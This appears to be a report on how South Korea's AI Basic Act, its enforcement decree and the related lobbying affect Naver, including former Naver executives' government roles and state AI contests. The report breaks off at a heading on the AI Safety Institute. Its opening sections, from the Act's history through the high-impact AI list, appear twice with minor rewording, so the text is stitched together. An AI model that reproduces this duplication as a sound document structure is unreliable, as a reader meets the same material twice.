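# Naver and Korean AI governance: the AI Basic Act and the Korean AI Safety Institute

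## What the AI Basic Act requires of Naver

Naver is South Korea's largest internet portal company. It began in 1999 as a search engine and now also runs shopping, payment, webtoon and cloud businesses. Since 2021 it has trained its own large language models. The current family, HyperCLOVA X, powers features in Naver's services, including AI Briefing, which puts a machine-written summary on the search results page. Naver's cloud arm also sells other firms access to HyperCLOVA X. Naver therefore both develops AI models and offers them to the public, and Korean law attaches duties to each role.

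The AI Basic Act, a framework law on developing AI and building trust in it, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers it, and an enforcement decree, a government regulation under the Act, sets detailed thresholds and procedures. Most of the Act concerns industrial promotion. The duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36, and Article 36 applies only to firms without an address in Korea.

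### From nineteen bills to one Act

Members of the National Assembly that convened in May 2024 introduced 19 AI bills, which the Assembly merged into one. It passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, according to *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a client note from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The country was in crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, but both main parties overwhelmingly supported the bill, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, which is probably why some English accounts date it to that month.

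When it announced the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) grouped the Act's contents under three headings: new institutions (including a national AI committee and a safety institute), support for industry, and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. The Act ties duties to risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, but unlike the European law, it does not ban any type of AI system outright.

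MSIT had promised a draft of the decree by the end of June 2025 but did not publish the first one until 8 September (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). An updated draft came out on 12 November, at the start of a 40-day comment period, and the final decree took effect together with the Act.

By then the Assembly had amended the law, passing changes on 30 December 2025 that the government promulgated two days before the Act came into force. Some applied immediately, but the rest had to wait for a revised decree, which the government approved on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Those remaining changes took effect on 21 July.

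These July amendments promote AI. Public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy. The state may help pay for AI services for people who have trouble using them, and it may direct a government-backed venture fund towards AI start-ups. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarised the draft of the revised decree in May. The draft counted job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region as "AI-vulnerable", along with disabled and older people. The package adds nothing to Naver's duties but may bring it some business, since under the draft a supplier could qualify for the procurement preference by having an industry association confirm that its product uses AI.

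### Who counts as an AI business operator

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", which are companies that either develop and provide AI or use a developer's AI to offer their own products or services. The Korean term for the second kind translates roughly as "user-operator". People who only receive the finished product are "users" in the ordinary sense and have no duties under the Act.

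The lawyer 이 (2026), in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, gives the standard example of a user-operator, an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. If that model were HyperCLOVA X, Naver would be the developer, and the shop, as the user-operator, would have to tell its customers that they were dealing with AI. A company does not become an operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

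One company can hold several of these positions at once. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide to the Act and the final decree, gives the example of a firm that builds a generative model and uses it to screen loan applications. That firm is both a developer and a user-operator, and it has obligations for both generative and high-impact AI. Naver's position likewise has to be determined for each service.

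### Generative AI: notice and labels

The Act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce text, sound, images, video or other content. HyperCLOVA X clearly meets this definition. Article 31 imposes two duties, which are easy to confuse.

The first duty is to tell people, before they use the service, that it runs on generative or high-impact AI. The operator can give this notice in the terms of use, in a manual or contract, or on the screen. The other duty is to label the output. For ordinary output, the operator may use either a label that people can perceive or a machine-readable one such as a watermark. Synthetic sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing need a label that users can clearly recognise, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

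Some uses of AI are exempt from some or all of these requirements. One exemption covers AI that the operator uses only for its own internal work. Another applies where the use of AI is obvious. According to Shin & Kim, the product's name, the wording on the screen and any text on the output all count towards making it obvious.

Under MSIT's guidance, how a portal like Naver should disclose AI-generated output depends on whether the output stays inside the service. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, output that stays inside may carry a flexible disclosure, such as a logo, a pop-up or an interface notice, while output that people can download or share should carry clearer identification.

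### The training-compute threshold

Article 32 sets extra safety duties for very large systems. The final decree defines these by three conditions, all of which must hold:

- the total computation that went into training is at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers);
- the system applies state-of-the-art AI technology;
- the system could affect people's basic rights broadly and seriously.

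An operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a risk-management system, and submit the results to the minister. Lee mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. The decree counts the total operations used in training.

By a common rule of thumb, training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration names HyperCLOVA X or any other Korean model as reaching it. On this evidence, Naver might come to have duties under Article 32, but it is not known to have them now.

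### High-impact AI

The heaviest duties attach to high-impact AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that someone uses in one of the areas the Act lists. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out ten:

- energy supply
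- drinking-water production
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessment
- the main operation of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on eligibility for a service
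- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by decree.

Article 33 requires every operator to check whether an AI product is high-impact before offering it. If the answer is unclear, the operator can ask MSIT for formal confirmation. This procedure is separate from the new procurement check.

If a Naver system counts as high-impact AI, Article 34 requires plans for managing risk, explaining the AI's results and protecting users, as well as human oversight. The explanation must cover the main criteria behind a result and an outline of the training data, as far as technically possible.

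## What the AI Basic Act requires of Naver

Naver is South Korea's largest internet portal company. It began in 1999 as a search engine and now also runs shopping, payment, webtoon and cloud businesses. It has trained its own large language models since 2021. The current family, HyperCLOVA X, powers features in Naver's services, including AI Briefing, which puts a machine-written summary on the search results page. Naver's cloud arm also sells other firms access to HyperCLOVA X. Naver therefore both develops AI models and offers them to the public, and Korean law attaches duties to each role.

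The AI Basic Act, a framework law on developing AI and building trust in it, has applied since 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers it, and an enforcement decree, a government regulation under the Act, specifies thresholds and procedures. Most of the Act is about promoting industry. The duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36, and Article 36 applies only to firms without an address in Korea.

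### From nineteen bills to one Act

Members of the National Assembly that convened in May 2024 introduced 19 AI bills, which the Assembly merged into one. It passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, according to *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a client note from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The vote came during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, but Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* reports that both main parties overwhelmingly supported the bill. The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, which is probably why some English accounts date it to that month.

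In its announcement of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) grouped the Act's contents under three headings: new institutions (including a national AI committee and a safety institute), support for industry, and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. The Act ties duties to risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, but unlike the EU law, it does not ban any type of AI system outright.

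MSIT had planned to release a draft of the decree by the end of June 2025 but did not publish one until 8 September (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). An updated draft followed on 12 November, at the start of a 40-day comment period, and the final decree took effect together with the Act.

By then the Assembly had amended the law. It passed the amendments on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated them two days before the Act came into force. Some applied from the Act's first day. The rest depended on a revised decree, which the government approved on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Those amendments took effect on 21 July.

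These July amendments promote AI and add nothing to Naver's duties. Public bodies must now give AI products and services priority consideration when they buy. The state may help pay for AI services for people who have trouble using them, and it may draw on a government-backed venture fund for AI start-ups. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarised the draft of the revised decree in May. The draft defined "AI-vulnerable" people broadly, including job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region as well as disabled and older people. The amendments may bring Naver some business, since under the draft a supplier could qualify for the procurement preference once an industry association confirmed that its product uses AI.

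### Who counts as an AI business operator

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", which are companies that either develop and provide AI or use AI provided by a developer to offer their own products or services. The Korean term for the second kind translates roughly as "user-operator". People who only receive the finished product are "users" in the ordinary sense and have no duties under the Act.

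In the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer 이 (2026) cites an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot as a typical user-operator. If that model were HyperCLOVA X, Naver would be the developer, and the shop, as the user-operator, would have to tell its customers that they were dealing with AI. A company does not become an operator merely because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

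One company can hold several of these positions at once. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide to the Act and the final decree, gives the example of a firm that builds a generative model and uses it to offer loan screening. That firm is both a developer and a user-operator, and it has obligations for both generative and high-impact AI. Naver's position likewise has to be assessed service by service.

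### Generative AI: notice and labels

The Act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce text, sound, images, video or other content. HyperCLOVA X clearly meets this definition. Article 31 imposes separate duties of notice and labelling, which are easy to confuse.

The operator must tell people that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI before they use it. This notice can appear in the terms of use, in a manual or contract, or on the screen. The operator must also label the output. For ordinary output, the label can be either one that people can perceive or a machine-readable one such as a watermark. Synthetic sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing need a label that the user can clearly recognise, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

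Some or all of these requirements do not apply when the operator uses AI only for its own internal work, or when the use of AI is obvious. Shin & Kim explain that the product's name, the wording on the screen and any text on the output all count in judging whether the use of AI is obvious.

Official guidance sets different disclosure standards for AI output depending on whether it can leave the service, which matters to a portal like Naver. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, output that stays inside a service may be disclosed flexibly, such as through a logo, pop-up or interface notice, but synthetic content that people can download or share should carry clearer identification.

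### The training-compute threshold

Article 32 sets extra safety duties for very large systems. The final decree defines these by three conditions, all of which must hold:

- the total computation that went into training is at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers);
- the system applies state-of-the-art AI technology;
- the system could affect people's basic rights broadly and seriously.

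An operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a risk-management system, and submit the results to the minister. The decree bases the threshold on the total operations accumulated over training, not on operations per second, as Lee mistakenly states. Operations per second measure a computer's speed.

By a common rule of thumb, training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration names HyperCLOVA X or any other Korean model as reaching it. Article 32 may apply to Naver in the future, but this evidence does not show that it applies now.

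### High-impact AI

The most detailed duties attach to high-impact AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that someone uses in one of the areas the Act lists. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out ten:

- energy supply
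- drinking-water production
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessment
- the main operation of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on eligibility for a service
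- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by decree.

Article 33 requires every operator to check whether an AI product is high-impact before offering it. If this is unclear, the operator can ask MSIT for formal confirmation. A help desk also gives free advice, but it does not decide whether a product is high-impact.

If an AI system is high-impact, Article 34 requires its operator to have a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining the AI's results, a plan for protecting users, and human oversight. The explanation must cover the main criteria behind a result and an outline of the training data, according to the lawyer 이 (2026) in the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. The operator must keep records of these measures for five years. It must also post their main points at its premises or on its website, with the name and contact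 details of the person who oversees the system, though it may leave out trade secrets. Under Article 35, operators should also try to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, and public bodies are to favour products that have been assessed this way.

### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. A domestic company such as Naver can be fined directly only for failing to give advance notice. If it omits labels or neglects the high-impact duties, MSIT first issues a corrective order, and the company is fined only if it disobeys. Naver's annual revenue exceeds 10 trillion won, so the maximum fine is less than two minutes of revenue. Lee compares it with the European maximum of 35 million euros and doubts that it would matter much to most medium-sized or large companies. An order to stop or correct a service would presumably matter more to Naver than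 the fine.

As of early December 2026, MSIT was still holding back investigations, corrective orders and fines under a grace period that began on 22 January 2026 and will last at least a year. During this period it will investigate only in extreme cases, such as a fatal accident or a serious violation of human rights. As 이 stresses, the grace period suspends the sanctions but leaves the duties in place. If Naver omitted a compulsory label today, it would be in breach, although MSIT would be unlikely to act.

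### The two-step test, in three cases

Under MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI, a system must meet two conditions to count as high-impact. First, it must be used in a listed area. The area depends on the use, not the company's industry, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls in the hiring area. Second, the system's effect must be significant. This depends on the scope and severity of the risk, how often harm might occur, what a malfunction would lead to, and how much a human actually intervenes.

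The cases below are illustrations, not official rulings.

**A generative search summary, such as AI Briefing,** is not high-impact AI when it covers train times or a film. It fails at step one because general web search is not a listed area. Health questions are closer to the line, but the health-care item covers the provision and use of health services, and a paragraph on a drug's side effects does not decide anyone's treatment. On that reading, the summary stays outside the listed area, though the same model in a hospital's triage software would have to go on to step two. Article 31 still applies to Naver. Because the summary appears inside the service, an on-screen notice should be enough. The words "AI Briefing" at the top might make the use of AI obvious enough for an exemption, but a company would be unwise to rely on the name alone.

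Suppose Naver sold employers a tool built on HyperCLOVA X that scores and ranks job applicants. Hiring is a listed area, so whether the tool is high-impact AI depends on step two. A ranking in effect determines who is eliminated. Naver might reply that a recruiter makes the final decision, but 이 thinks this defence is weak if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. A screen with only an approval button would even leave a record that the human role was a formality. Naver's argument would be stronger if recruiters read the applications themselves and often departed from the ranking. Otherwise the tool is high-impact AI, and Naver must meet the Article 34 duties and notify users.

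**A tool that only corrects spelling in applications** is also used in hiring, so it passes step one. It fails step two because it helps the reader or writer and doesn't eliminate any applicants. The operator should still record how it reached that conclusion, since the review is compulsory and the company cannot prove it did one without a record. If the tool passed its error counts to a scoring system, it would start to influence who gets the job, and the answer to step two would change. If it used a generative model to rewrite sentences, Article 31 could apply regardless of the result of the high-impact test.

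### What lawyers still found unclear in November 2026

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the ranking tool if Naver uses it in-house, on its own applicants. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised a similar problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. The Act defines operators as companies that "provide" AI or AI-based services. A bank that screens loans with its own model could argue that it provides loans, not AI. It would then be neither a developer nor a user-operator, and the applicant might never learn that AI had judged the case. Kang's point was that the text leaves room for this argument, though she did not claim that in-house AI is exempt. She also pointed out that people who do not know about the AI cannot contest its result.

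In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports the federation's objection that AI for internal use faces the same regulation as AI for customers. Kang fears that the Act will not cover in-house systems, while the federation assumes that it does. They cannot both be right about the present text, and a large company with many internal tools has reason to want an answer.

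Kang also found the listed areas unclear. It is uncertain whether "loan assessment" and the related terms cover insurance pricing or automated investment, or whether hiring includes other personnel decisions. When an employee consults an AI score before making a decision, someone has to determine how much the score influenced it, and there are few criteria for doing so. Kang said some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but are not high-impact.

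AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the Act does not adequately address how their developers and the companies that run them should share responsibility, or how victims obtain redress. An agent may take many steps in a short time, so investigators need records to reconstruct an accident. A model that was sound when its developer supplied it may also become faulty after later training or an update. Human oversight, which the Act requires for high-impact AI, is difficult too, because a check at the end may come after the damage and approving every step defeats the purpose of the agent. Naver faces the question of shared responsibility whenever another company builds an agent on HyperCLOVA X.

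Several bills would settle parts of this. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendments that Assembly members introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would require operators to set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another would split the labelling duty, so that developers add machine-readable marks and the companies that run services add visible ones. A third would classify job placement and work allocation as high-impact areas. All nine were at an early stage in August.

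On 6 November, the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a framework under which ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify current standards rather than add to companies' duties. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports an exception for misuse that threatens life, safety or basic rights and that existing law cannot handle. The framework guides ministries, but members of the Assembly introduced the bill on agents.

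## What Naver and its trade association argued, and what the law became

Naver could affect the Act and its decree through its executives' public statements and through its trade association, K-Internet, which could lobby for the industry. Since 2025, former Naver executives have also held senior government posts. These channels are distinct, because K-Internet also represents Naver's competitors and a minister who once worked at Naver does not speak for the company.

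### Ha Jung-woo's two proposals

On 31 July 2024, while the AI bills were before the Assembly, Ha Jung-woo, the head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, spoke at a seminar co-hosted by members of both main parties. He urged the Assembly to pass a basic law but to prepare it carefully, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*. He thought a good law would probably take a long time, and if so, he wanted two shorter acts to go ahead quickly, one to promote the AI industry and one to spread AI literacy.

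Three weeks later Ha reversed the order, recommending that the government and parliament start with the narrower laws rather than spend time and energy on an all-encompassing one (Yoo, 2024, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*). He also warned against modelling Korea's rules on the EU AI Act, because Korea's social, political and legal situation was "completely different".

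The two proposals are mostly consistent. In both, Ha wanted the same pair of narrow laws and worried about how long a comprehensive one would take. He offered the narrow laws as a fallback in July but put them first in August. He may have grown more pessimistic about the Assembly, though the August wording is Yoo's paraphrase and Ha may have put it more conditionally. The Assembly passed a single Act less than five months after the seminar, so his pessimism was misplaced.

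On both occasions Ha talked mainly about "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build AI with its own data, infrastructure and workforce. In August he also pressed for much larger state investment. Naver had a commercial interest in this because it was already selling sovereign AI to countries such as Saudi Arabia.

### K-Internet's case for waiting

K-Internet's members include Naver and Kakao, but also Coupang, Google Korea, Netflix's Korean arm and Meta. Across its statements between December 2024 and April 2025, the association argued that the regulatory part of the Act should be delayed by two or three years because the Act does not make clear what high-impact AI is. It said unclear duties cost companies money and delay their products, which would set Korea back too far while it is trying to catch up with the leaders.

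K-Internet's research institute made most of these arguments in a paper on 31 December 2024, five days after the Assembly's vote. According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute objected that the Act gave no specific standard for a "significant impact", so a company developing a new product could not tell whether the duties would apply. Park Seong-ho, the association's chairman, repeated the point at an Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, also criticised the uncertainty at the hearing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

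The objection was fair, and lawyers were still raising versions of it in November 2026. But Park also complained that defining the term in subordinate rules, or through official interpretation, would make it hard for companies to respond quickly. Those are the usual ways to make a broad statute precise, so he could not easily object to both them and the vagueness unless he wanted the Assembly to rewrite the definition itself.

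Before the vote, Lee Hae-min, the legislator and former Google employee who proposed the term "high-impact", had defended it in Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. She said that "high-risk" and "high-impact" cover much the same industries, but that she wanted the law to protect people affected by AI they don't use, such as a celebrity whose voice was used to train a model. She also wanted a flexible framework to which the Assembly could add specific laws later.

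Civil-society groups thought the definition too narrow. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, describes their objections to the draft decree of November 2025, which added no new areas to the Act's list and recognised a significant impact in only a few specific cases. The high-impact duties would probably not have applied to Hyundai Steel's robot patrol dogs, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers at its Dangjin plant. Nor would they probably have applied to hospitals, employers and banks that use AI to diagnose patients, choose staff or assess loans, because the draft treated them as "users". An employer that bought an applicant-ranking tool from Naver would then owe applicants no explanation, although Naver would have duties as the supplier. This weakens Lee Hae-min's defence, since rejected applicants are the kind of affected people she wanted to protect. 김 reports that in September 2026 twelve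 Assembly members introduced a bill that would give people a right to demand an explanation of an AI decision, contest it and seek redress.

K-Internet also argued in its paper that risk assessment, certification and impact assessment would burden companies and slow down product launches. It made this prediction more than a year before the duties applied. Park used labelling as his example at a press conference on 23 April 2025, asking his audience to imagine a ten-second disclaimer on a short AI voice clip, according to Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*. The final rules require a clear label on realistic synthetic sound but exempt obvious uses of AI.

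Lee Hae-min disputed that rules hold an industry back, pointing out that the car industry grew alongside traffic lights. MSIT responded by promising "minimum necessary regulation", a phrase from Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Civil society critics called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent". Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, complained that the Act banned nothing, whereas the EU prohibits uses such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Lee had already rejected bans, arguing that "you cannot regulate imagination".

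The paper warned that a restrictive, European-style law would widen Korea's gap with countries that regulate more lightly, such as the United States and Japan. At the February hearing, MSIT cited a March 2024 survey that put Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology. But the same survey put lightly regulated Japan 1.5 years behind and Europe only 1.0. The survey predates the EU AI Act's entry into force, so it cannot show that strict rules are harmless, but it also gives no reason to blame regulation for the gap. Jang Jun-young, a lawyer, told the hearing that Korea was in a "golden time", meaning the eleven months left before the Act took effect. His point supports using those months well but gives little support to a three-year delay.

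Park's request also changed. In February he wanted the promotional provisions to start first and the regulatory ones to phase in over a grace period of two to three years. By April he was calling for a three-year postponement and noted that a bill proposing one had been submitted. But he doubted that postponement alone was the best solution and wanted to see the draft decree before judging.

When MSIT published the first draft in September 2025, it refused to suspend the duties but offered a grace period on fines, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that MSIT soon set the grace period at a minimum of one year, with consulting and financial support for companies. K-Internet had wanted the duties themselves delayed, while civil-society critics objected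 even to delaying the fines.

### Requests and outcomes

Foreign companies lobbied too. CCIA, a US technology trade association, asked MSIT to hold off enforcing the law for at least six months, and preferably a year, because the ministry would finish its 400 pages of guidelines so late. It also asked MSIT to drop the training-compute threshold, which it thought would cover American developers but not Korean or Chinese ones.

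| Request | Who made it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow promotion and literacy laws before a comprehensive one | Ha, August 2024 | No. The Assembly passed one Act covering promotion and regulation. |
| A clearer definition of high-impact AI | K-Internet | Partly. MSIT issued a guideline and a confirmation procedure, but lawyers still find gaps. |
| A delay of two to three years for the regulatory provisions | K-Internet | No. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026. |
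| A moratorium on enforcement for six months to a year | CCIA | Largely. MSIT is holding back most investigations and fines for at least a year. |
| Wider exemptions from notice and labelling | K-Internet | Partly. The exemptions cover obvious and internal uses. |
| No training-compute threshold | CCIA | No. The threshold stayed, alongside two further conditions. |
| Bans on the most dangerous uses | Digital Justice Network | No. |

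Industry got more of what it asked for than civil society did, but the table cannot show that any request caused the result beside it. The government already leaned toward industry's position. Yoo reported in August 2024, before the Act existed, that Korea had made clear it would put innovation ahead of regulating risks. The grace period is also closer to CCIA's request than to the three years K-Internet requested, and a ministry that believed in minimum regulation might have chosen it without lobbying.

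A provision that MSIT changed after a submission, for reasons that the submission gave, would be better evidence of influence. The compute threshold may be one such case. CCIA asked that, if MSIT kept the threshold, the decree itself state all three conditions for the extra safety duties, which the draft had left to guidelines. The final decree states them. But in its press release on the draft, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) described a public survey on the whole package of rules, so others may have asked for the same change. Naver, whose models are not known to reach the threshold, had less at stake than its American competitors.

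Lobbying continued after the Act took effect. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an international trade body, asked MSIT to delay its notice on how companies should carry out the safety duties until the government had finished revising the Act (BSA, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026).

### From Naver into government

On 15 June 2025 President Lee Jae Myung appointed Ha senior presidential secretary for AI, a post Lee had just created. Ha had spent nine years in Naver's AI division and had led the development of its Korean language model (The Korea Times, *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI*, 2025). About a week later Lee chose Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister (Ahn, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*, 2025). MSIT therefore drafted the decree under a minister from one of Naver's competitors,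 while Ha worked in the presidential office.

Ha left in spring 2026 to run for parliament and lost. On 30 August the president named him standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries. The president chairs the committee, and Ha's full-time post has the same rank as a minister's, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Two years earlier, as a Naver executive, he had complained that nobody asked his opinion when the government was preparing its first national AI committee.

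Ha chaired the 6 November 2026 meeting where the committee adopted its framework for AI legislation. The framework puts amending existing laws ahead of writing new ones. According to 김, the committee chose this approach because of the number of bills being introduced. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The framework allows separate laws for defence, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and possibly for data centres, where speed matters to industry.

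In 2024, Ha wanted new narrow laws ahead of a comprehensive one. Now that the comprehensive Act exists, his committee prefers to amend it. The priority on promotion is still much the same, and companies would welcome the promise to clarify duties instead of adding them. Naver would benefit, as would every other AI business operator.

Other former Naver executives besides Ha hold high office. Han Seong-sook, the company's chief executive from 2017 to 2022, became minister for small businesses in 2025. The Assembly confirmed her as prime minister on 30 June 2026, according to TechNews' *韓聖淑成韓國史上第 2 位女總理，出身科技業曾任 Naver 執行長* (2026). That month 박 wrote of a "Naver division" at the centre of national AI strategy. The label covered Han, Ha and Choi Hwi-young, an earlier Naver chief who became culture minister in 2025.

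At Han's confirmation hearing, opposition member Cho Jung-hun asked whether a prime minister from Naver could curb the company's market dominance. She replied that at Naver she had focused on helping small merchants, about 700,000 of whom could now do business online, and that she would correct whatever needed correcting (박, 2026, *한성숙 후보에 송곳 질문..."네이버 출신 총리가 네이버 독과점 막을 수 있나"*). She left open whether she would curb Naver's dominance as prime minister. The opposition boycotted the committee's report on her nomination, so the ruling party adopted it alone (Yi, 2026, *Soon-to-be PM Han carries high expectation for AI transformation*).

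It is uncertain how much power she has over AI policy. In Global Finance's *Former Tech CEO Named as South Korea’s 2nd Female PM*, the political scientist Hannes Mosler describes the premiership as "largely administrative" and thinks her influence depends on how far the president lets her direct industrial policy.

The sharpest conflict-of-interest charge against Ha concerns another company, the AI start-up Upstage. On 10 November 2026 the opposition legislator Cho Bae-sook told the Assembly's budget committee that Ha had advised Upstage and held 10,000 of its shares while he worked at Naver. MSIT chose Upstage for a state AI project after Ha had joined the government, and Cho questioned whether the process was fair. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, replied that experts had made the assessment and that Ha had no influence on it, according to 이 (2026), in *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기…정부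 "영향력 없었다"*. Ryu's ministry ran the selection, so his denial is not independent, but the facts Cho cited show only that Ha once had ties to Upstage and that the company was later chosen. Edaily's *하정우 논란 다시 보니…‘7명 스타트업’ 시절 일을 현재 잣대로 재단했나* (2026) had reported in June that Ha returned the shares when he entered public office, and that transaction also became controversial.

The Act provides for conflicts of this kind in Article 9, which covers the exclusion and recusal of members of the National AI Strategy Committee (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

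### Two state contests, one lost and one won

Naver lost in the same project. MSIT was giving selected teams access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, to build Korean foundation models and release them as open source. Ha had recommended much the same policy in lectures shortly before he joined the government. The project matches his ideas from Naver more closely than any part of the AI Basic Act does, although many other people also wanted a national model.

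On 15 January 2026 MSIT eliminated Naver Cloud after the first stage and advanced LG AI Research, Upstage and SK Telecom. The reason was the encoders in Naver's model, the components that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. According to Naver's technical report, the video and audio encoders used the weights (the learned numerical values) of an existing open model without further training. MSIT required each team to start from fresh weights and train them itself. Ryu told reporters that using an outside encoder is common, but that leaving its weights frozen broke the project's basic condition. After the evaluation had closed, Naver explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) gives the full exchange.

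Naver's defeat counts against the idea that former executives could easily steer contracts to their old employers, because Ha was then the president's senior secretary for AI, but it doesn't rule out influence elsewhere. LG, the science minister's former employer, came first, but that proves no more about favouritism than Upstage's success does. In August 2026 Ha called for a review of whether the project remained viable and left open the possibility of a new one. A new competition could give Naver another chance, so his part in that review is a more direct test of his independence than the Upstage affair.

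Naver won the next contest on 3 September 2026, three days after Ha's first press conference as vice-chair, when MSIT chose a Naver Cloud consortium over one led by SK Telecom to build a foundation model for cybersecurity. The ministry praised the consortium's technology, strategy and broad partnership, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The 32 members include two LG companies, the Financial Security Institute and the operator of Korea's nuclear plants. They plan to train one model based on HyperCLOVA X for defence and another based on LG's EXAONE for offensive capabilities.

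The stated reasons are plausible for a consortium of this size, and the close dates are not evidence that Ha intervened. The direct subsidy is also modest. The state will lend up to 256 GPUs for ten months, about 6 per cent of the total, while Naver Cloud is to contribute 4,000 of the same type and LG 256 of an older one. The consortium's data may be worth more to Naver than the loan, since part of the 830 terabytes comes from organisations that run critical national infrastructure.

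## Naver's safety framework and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Basic Act leaves most safety testing to the companies that build and run AI. Naver sets rules for its own testing in its AI Safety Framework (ASF), which it rewrote in July 2026. The Korean AI Safety Institute (AISI) can provide an outside check, but only if a developer gives it access.

### What AISI can and cannot do

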